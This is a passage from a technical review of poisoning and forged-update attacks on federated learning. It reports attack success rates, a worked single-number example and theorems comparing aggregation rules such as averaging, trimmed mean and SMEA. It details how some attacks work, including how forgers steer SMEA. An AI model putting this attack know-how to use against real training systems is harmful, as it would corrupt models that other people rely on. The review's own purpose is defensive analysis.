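The attacker prepares these images on a single trained network, and the victim trains a new one from scratch. Geiping and colleagues found that the gradients stayed aligned throughout the victim's training, even though the parameters changed. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the attacker altered 0.05 per cent of the images. Preparing the images took less than four hours on a graphics processor.

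Success depended on how closely the attacker's network resembled the victim's. In a standard test on CIFAR10, images prepared on one type of network worked in 45 per cent of cases against the same type and in 8 per cent against a very different one. When the very different type was also used to prepare the images, the success rate against it rose from 8 to 35 per cent. Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose models the researchers could not inspect, ranked the wrong label first in one run out of five.

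Later work found that success rates varied widely from one attack to another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, applied the method to 100 photographs of planes, trying every wrong label for each. The attacker knew the training data and the type of network. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks worked every time and 17 per cent worked in fewer than 40 per cent of trials. Images that a clean model classified confidently were the hardest to attack.

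Lu and colleagues derived a threshold for the share of poisoned data needed to reach chosen parameters, and Xu and colleagues also adapted it to neural networks. The threshold is higher when the honest data pulls more strongly in the opposite direction. A client that forges its updates faces no such threshold under plain averaging.

None of these tests used federated clients, but *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) tests an attack on vehicles that jointly train a detector of malicious activity. The attacker changes the most informative features of harmless examples to values typical of extreme malicious ones, but keeps the label "harmless". Accuracy on clean data stayed almost constant as the number of attacked vehicles grew. To find the informative features, the attacker needs a model to analyse, which could be one trained on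 the vehicle's own data. *PoiCGAN*, however, says that attacks that keep correct labels typically have low success rates because the altered features are not distinct enough for the model to learn.

Using data prepared in advance to lower accuracy on all inputs has proved harder. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used gradient inversion to create images that make a network's units output zero and stop learning. They crafted the images on their own deliberately damaged model, added 200 of them to the 60,000 MNIST digits, and trained a separate network on the shuffled mixture. After five passes through the data, accuracy was usually between 86 and 88 per cent, compared with 96 per cent without the poison.

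This is a large effect for a third of a per cent of the data, but the evidence is preliminary. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, on one small network outside federated learning, and some of the poisoned networks recovered within the five passes. When the researchers added 2,000 images spread over all ten labels, accuracy returned almost to normal. Accuracy would also fall by about 9 or 10 points if the network stopped recognising one digit, a much narrower failure than a general loss of ability. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell which happened.

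The closest test with federated clients is in *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than the work on norm bounding. Before federated training begins, each malicious client trains an image generator on its own data and replaces its photographs with distorted versions that keep their labels. Whenever the server selects the client, the unmodified training code makes five passes over these images, so the test includes many local steps. The attacker never needs to see the global model.

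The table shows the model's accuracy when all 100 clients held similar data and 20 were selected per round. CIFAR100 is a harder set of photographs with 100 classes.

| Dataset and attack | No attack | 10% of clients malicious | 30% of clients malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, flipped labels | 76.3% | 75.0% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR10, generated images | 76.3% | 73.8% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR100, flipped labels | 55.7% | 52.5% | 46.7% |
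| CIFAR100, generated images | 55.7% | 47.6% | 37.3% |

The generated images did more damage than flipped labels, especially on the harder task, so better data helps an attacker who cannot see the model. Even with these images, the CIFAR10 model kept most of its accuracy when nearly a third of the clients were malicious. In the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, which used a different network and a single step at a time, forged gradients making up 1 per cent of each batch reduced a CIFAR10 model's accuracy to chance.

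## Whether the two threats need different defences

An operator has to choose an aggregation rule before knowing whether attackers will poison data or forge updates, and three theoretical papers seem to give conflicting advice. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) prove that a rule built to withstand forged updates also gives the best possible protection against poisoned data, up to a constant factor. Peng and colleagues prove that plain averaging has a better guarantee than such rules when attackers change only labels and clients' data differ greatly. Boudou and colleagues prove that forged updates can harm a model's performance on new examples more than poisoned data can.

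These results are compatible because they differ in what the attacker can do, which errors are measured and which rules are studied. A small example shows how each difference changes the answer.

### A single-number example

Suppose the model is a single number θ, and each client's data is a number x between −1 and 1. The client's loss is ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x. Under plain averaging, training ends with θ equal to the average of the clients' numbers.

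The attacker controls five of the 15 clients. Of the ten honest clients, five hold 1 and five hold −1, so the best model for them is θ = 0. The training error is the amount by which the honest clients' average loss exceeds its minimum. Here, that error is ½θ².

A data poisoner can make its five clients send any number from −1 to 1, and it does the most damage by storing 1 on all of them. The server then receives ten 1s and five −1s. Plain averaging ends at 5/15, or one third, for a training error of about 0.06. Trimmed mean, set to expect five attackers, discards the five lowest and five highest numbers. This removes every −1, so it ends at 1, for a training error of 0.5.

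A forger can submit any number, so the damage under plain averaging has no limit. Under trimmed mean, the server discards the forger's five enormous numbers along with the five −1s, which leaves only the honest 1s, and training ends at 1 again.

Trimmed mean therefore limits a client that forges updates to the same damage as one that poisons its data. But if the operator could be sure that no client forges updates, plain averaging would be the better choice here.

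### The same guarantee against both attackers

The 2022 theorem by Farhadkhani and colleagues compared the models that each attacker could reach when the server simply adds up the gradients. Their 2024 paper asks how well the best algorithm can withstand each attacker. It considers n clients, of which the attacker controls f, and describes the learning problem with two quantities:

- ζ² measures heterogeneity. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient.
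- μ measures how steeply the honest clients' loss rises away from its minimum. Wherever the loss is e above the minimum, the squared length of its gradient is at least 2μe.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that poisoned data alone can force a training error of order

(f/n) × (ζ²/μ)

on any algorithm. Doubling the attacker's share of the clients roughly doubles the unavoidable error, and so does doubling ζ².

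The proof uses the same argument as the earlier case of 80 clients at 0 and 20 at 1. In the single-number example, ζ² and μ both equal 1, and the server receives ten 1s and five −1s. The best model for the honest clients is 0 if the attacker controls five of the clients at 1, and 1 if the attacker controls the five at −1. Any model is at least 0.5 away from one of these, so in one of the two cases the training error is at least ½ × 0.5², or 0.125.

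For the other half of the result, they analyse trimmed mean with momentum. Each honest client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which reduces the random noise that attackers could hide in. Even if f clients send arbitrary vectors, the error that remains after many rounds is at most

9λζ²/(2μ), where λ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

If the attacker's share stays below some fixed level under one half, λ is at most a constant times f/n, so the guarantee against forged updates has the same order as the unavoidable error under poisoned data. The number of training rounds also matches, provided the loss does not curve far more sharply in some directions than in others. By this measure, an operator who defends against forged updates therefore gives up no protection against poisoned data.

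Bounds of the same order can still differ greatly. With 5 attackers among 15 clients, λ is 12, so the guarantee allows an error of 54, 432 times the unavoidable error of 0.125. The actual error of trimmed mean in the example was 0.5. The theorem shows that no other rule could improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor, but that factor could matter a great deal in practice.

The condition on μ holds for some non-convex losses, but not for neural networks in general. Farhadkhani and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold more widely but leave the proof to future work.

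They also consider honest clients with some bad examples in their data. If b of each client's m examples are corrupt, the unavoidable error grows by an amount of order (b/m) × (σ²/μ), where σ² measures how much the gradients of a client's good examples vary. To achieve this order, each client computes a gradient for every example and sends their trimmed mean to the server. The server can't do this trimming because it receives only one combined update from each client. Clients therefore need their own defence against scattered bad examples, whichever rule the server uses.

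If clients' data differ greatly, an attacker does more damage by corrupting whole clients than by scattering the same share of bad examples across clients. Differences between clients do not increase the term for scattered examples, because that term does not contain ζ, which measures those differences.

### When only the labels are false

The data poisoner in that theorem can store any data, including inputs that produce very large gradients. Peng and colleagues study a weaker attacker, who can change any share of the labels on some clients but does not change the inputs.

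False labels can disturb the gradient only to a limited extent because, as in the earlier logistic regression example, the length of the features limits the gradient whatever the label. Peng and colleagues proved that the disturbance has a fixed limit for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. They also measured limited disturbances in small neural networks.

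Write δ for the share of poisoned clients, and A for the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient. The error that poisoning adds to a plain average is exactly

δ × (average poisoned gradient − average honest gradient),

so its length is at most δA. If the attacker controls a tenth of the clients, averaging reduces the disturbance to a tenth of its size.

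A robust rule may also discard or dampen unusual honest updates, so its error depends on ξ, the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. (ζ² limits the average squared distance.) The error is at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule. When the attacker share δ is below one third, no rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ), which is larger than δ.

Over a long training run, these limits lead to final errors of order δ²A² for averaging and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule. The error is the squared length of the honest loss's gradient, averaged over the rounds, so the loss need not be convex. Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². Averaging therefore achieves the best possible order whenever A is not much larger than ξ. This is the case in softmax regression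 if each honest client holds examples of a single class that no other honest client has.

The table gives the orders in that case and their values when a tenth of the clients are poisoned. FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average. Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from a reference point.

| Rule | Order of the error | With 10% of clients poisoned |
|---|---|---|
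| Plain averaging | δ²ξ² | 0.010ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020ξ² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.100ξ² |

These are upper limits, so a rule with a larger value does not necessarily perform worse. The entry for trimmed mean also leaves out a factor that grows with the number of honest clients or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller.

In the single-number example, A and ξ are both 1 and δ is one third. Averaging ended at one third, where the squared gradient is 1/9, which equals δ²A². Trimmed mean ended at 1, where the squared gradient is 1, which equals δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)². Trimmed mean does better if all ten honest clients hold −1, because it then discards the poisoned 1s and ends at the right answer, −1, while averaging ends at −1/3.

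### What the experiments with one poisoned client found

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction with ten clients, one of them poisoned. In the most extreme split of the handwritten digits, each client held all the images of one digit. The poisoned client relabelled digit b as 9 − b or, in a stronger version, as whichever digit the current model considered least likely. Averaging was the most accurate rule in this split for softmax regression and a small neural network, and it was also the most accurate for a network trained on CIFAR10. When all clients held similar data, averaging was clearly the least accurate rule for softmax regression.

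The extreme split is an unusual test because the poisoned client holds the only images of its digit, so no aggregation rule could teach the model that digit's true label. Robust rules can make matters worse by also discarding updates from honest clients, each of which holds the only images of another digit.

Another set of tests varied the differences between clients more gradually. The table shows the accuracy of a two-layer network on the digits. LFighter defends against false labels by sorting the clients' gradients into clusters and discarding the smaller, denser one.

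| Differences between clients | Labels flipped on one client | Averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Small | All | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Large | None | 94.1% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Large | All | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| Very large | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
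| Very large | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

When the differences were very large, averaging beat trimmed mean by 12.5 points under attack, but it led by 14.5 points without an attack. The attack lowered averaging's score by 9.5 points and trimmed mean's by 7.5. Averaging won because it used every honest client's data, not because it resisted the false labels better.

With large but less extreme differences between clients' data, FABA and LFighter beat averaging by about 11 points when the attacker flipped every label. So averaging is not always the best choice against false labels. It was the most reliable when clients had little data in common, and it still generally did best in the extreme split when two or three of the ten clients were poisoned.

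*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the comparison to systems without a server, in which clients exchange messages directly. Robust rules do not consistently beat a weighted average there either. The paper also points out that a data poisoner can do much worse than falsify labels. An attacker who can also change the inputs may be able to produce much larger gradients, in which case the argument for averaging no longer holds.

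### Why new examples give a different answer

A model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new examples. Its generalisation error is its average loss on new examples minus its average loss on the training data. Boudou and colleagues study this error through stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss on any example can change if someone replaces one training example on one honest client. A model that depends heavily on single examples is likely to generalise poorly.

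Their main results concern a robust rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, or SMEA. It considers every group of n − f updates, finds the group whose updates differ least from one another, and averages that group. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, gradients computed from data have length at most C, and each client holds m examples. After T rounds with a sufficiently small learning rate γ, poisoned data can raise the instability to at most

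2γC²T × (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)).

The last term would be there without any attack. If attackers forge updates and make up at least a third of the clients, the instability can instead reach at least the order of

γC²T × √(f/(n − 2f)).

The limit for poisoned data follows from how much SMEA's choice of updates can change. Replacing one honest example might make SMEA swap up to f of the n − f updates it averages. Each update has length at most C, so the swap moves the average by at most 2fC/(n − f). Because the loss is convex, the differences from earlier rounds do not grow by themselves.

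A forger can get around both parts of this argument. In the proof, half of the honest clients send C and the other half send −C. The forgers send a value above C but close enough that SMEA groups them with the honest clients that sent C, which makes the group's average larger than any honest update. The forgers also watch what one honest client sends. If its message shows that a training example has changed, they instead send an enormous value. SMEA discards it and training moves the model in the opposite direction, so that one example determines where the model ends up.

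Dividing the two orders gives the ratio of the generalisation errors:

(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)).

When f is n/3, this equals (2n/3)/(n/3), or 2, and it rises as the attackers approach half of the clients. It is about 3.0 with seven attackers among 15 clients, and about 5.1 with 49 among 100. The theorem gives the ratio only up to a constant factor, so a value of 2 does not mean that the error exactly doubles. With 15 clients, 5 attackers and one example per client, the constants in the proofs guarantee that the error is at least a third larger under forged updates.

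Boudou and colleagues also simulated this worst case with 15 clients, one example per client and five rounds, varying the number of attackers from one to seven. Forged updates produced a substantially larger generalisation error than the worst poisoned data in every case. With fewer than five attackers (less than a third of the clients), the evidence for a large gap is only numerical. The proved bounds there differ by a constant factor, which is at most about 1.125 for 10 attackers among 100 clients. A forger with so few clients has to share a group with honest clients from both sides, which limits how extreme the forged values can be.

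The simulation used artificial data built to make the attack work, so it does not predict the size of the gap on real data. For non-convex losses, the paper finds a similar difference between its upper bounds, but upper bounds alone cannot prove that the gap exists.

### How much of the gap comes from forging

The data poisoner in this comparison fixes the dataset before training, while the forger sees every message and can react to it. The ratio therefore reflects differences in timing and knowledge as well as the effect of forging. The single-number example can separate these effects.

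Suppose one of ten honest clients has a single training example, which is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Of the other nine, four always have −1 and five always have 1. Only one tenth of the honest loss is then uncertain, and the generalisation error is one twentieth of the distance between the two possible final models.

Against SMEA, a data poisoner who fixes the data in advance can separate the two models by at most 1.2. One who sees the honest messages and can revise the data can separate them by 2, moving the model to −1 in one case and 1 in the other. A forger can separate them by about 3.8. If the uncertain example is −1, the forger sends a number just above −3, SMEA groups it with the five honest −1s, and the model ends near −2. If the example is 1, the same method takes the model to about 1.8.

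The table gives the largest error for each attacker and rule. The training errors are for the original case with five honest clients on each side.

| Rule | Training error, poisoned data | Training error, forged updates | Generalisation error, data fixed in advance | Generalisation error, data revised | Generalisation error, forged updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.06 | No limit | 0.007 | 0.04 | No limit |
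| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SMEA | 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Under SMEA, letting the attacker revise the data raises the generalisation error from 0.06 to 0.10, and letting it forge updates raises the error to 0.19. Under trimmed mean, the whole increase comes from revising the data, because with a single parameter the rule never returns a number outside the range of the honest clients' values. Real models have many parameters, so this result does not directly apply to them. Boudou and colleagues leave open whether their lower bound for forged updates extends to trimmed mean.

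The training error under SMEA is four times as large with the forger as with the data poisoner. This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which allows such constant factors.

Plain averaging has the smallest generalisation error of the three rules against poisoned data. Boudou and colleagues show more generally that data poisoning adds no instability to plain averaging. They also warn that its training error may grow without limit if the poisoned data can be arbitrary. In the example, the training error stays small only because the system rejects numbers outside −1 to 1.

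### How the three results fit together

The main differences between the theorems are in their assumptions.

| Result | What attackers may corrupt | Error measured | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | All of a client's data, or its updates | Excess loss on honest data, with new examples drawn each round | Trimmed mean with momentum, compared with the best possible algorithm |
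| Peng and colleagues | Labels only | Squared gradient of the honest training loss | Plain averaging, compared with robust rules |
| Boudou and colleagues | Data fixed before training, or updates revised each round | Difference between the loss on new examples and on training data | SMEA |

Farhadkhani and colleagues assume in their main theorem that honest clients draw new examples every round. The model never trains repeatedly on one small dataset, so the result also covers performance on new data. Boudou and colleagues assume that each client reuses a fixed dataset. A phone keyboard that trains on recently typed text is closer to the first assumption, while a group of hospitals that trains repeatedly on the same archive of scans is closer to the second.

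The attackers' share of the clients also matters. The proved gap in generalisation starts when attackers control a third of the clients. That is far beyond any realistic share of a billion phones, but two dishonest members in a consortium of five banks would exceed it, at 40 per cent.

### Choosing a rule without knowing the attacker

Plain averaging is a reasonable choice only if the operator can rule out forged updates and limit the data clients train on. Proofs of training, for example, can force a client to derive its update from a dataset, but the operator must still check the range of the inputs. Without these safeguards, one forged update can do unlimited damage, which outweighs any advantage averaging has against false labels.

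An operator who does not know the attacker's capability should therefore start with a rule that limits forged updates. The 2024 theorem suggests that adding a separate rule for data poisoners would improve the worst-case training error by at most a constant factor. The main disadvantage of limiting forged updates is that honest users lose accuracy when clients' data differ. The operator can estimate this loss before any attack by training on known clean data with and without the rule. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, trimmed mean lowered accuracy by almost nothing when clients were similar and by 14.5 points when they had very little in common.

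If that loss is too high, the operator can limit each update's influence without discarding any updates. In the single-number example, the server could replace any number above 1 with 1 and any number below −1 with −1, then average. Either attacker could then move the model to at most one third, where the training error is about 0.06. A real operator does not know the honest range so exactly, but norm bounding and centred clipping work in a similar way. Without an attack, centred clipping lost 3 points in the hardest setting, far less than trimmed mean. In the benchmark described earlier, norm bounding also did better than trimmed mean against forged updates on handwritten digits.

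Clipping limits the influence of outlying updates but does not remove it. If all ten honest clients hold −1, clipping and averaging still leaves a training error of about 0.22, while trimmed mean leaves none. Discarding outliers is therefore more attractive than limiting their influence when honest clients largely agree, and less attractive when they do not.

Most robust rules also require the operator to specify how many attackers to expect. Setting the number too low can let forged updates through, but setting it too high discards more honest data. With 15 clients, a trimmed mean set for five attackers keeps only five values for each parameter, compared with 13 when it is set for one. The operator therefore benefits from estimating how many clients an attacker could realistically control, even without knowing which kind of attack to expect.

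If clients reuse fixed datasets and attackers may control a third of the clients, the operator should also limit the length of the combined update. Boudou and colleagues suggest this because attackers who forged updates made SMEA's output longer than any honest gradient, which attackers who only poison data cannot do.

None of the three theorems covers backdoors. A backdoor may leave both training and generalisation error almost unchanged, so a rule that performs well by these measures still needs separate tests against backdoors. Those tests should include honest clients with rare data, because Krum rejected such clients in the earlier experiment with pictures of planes.
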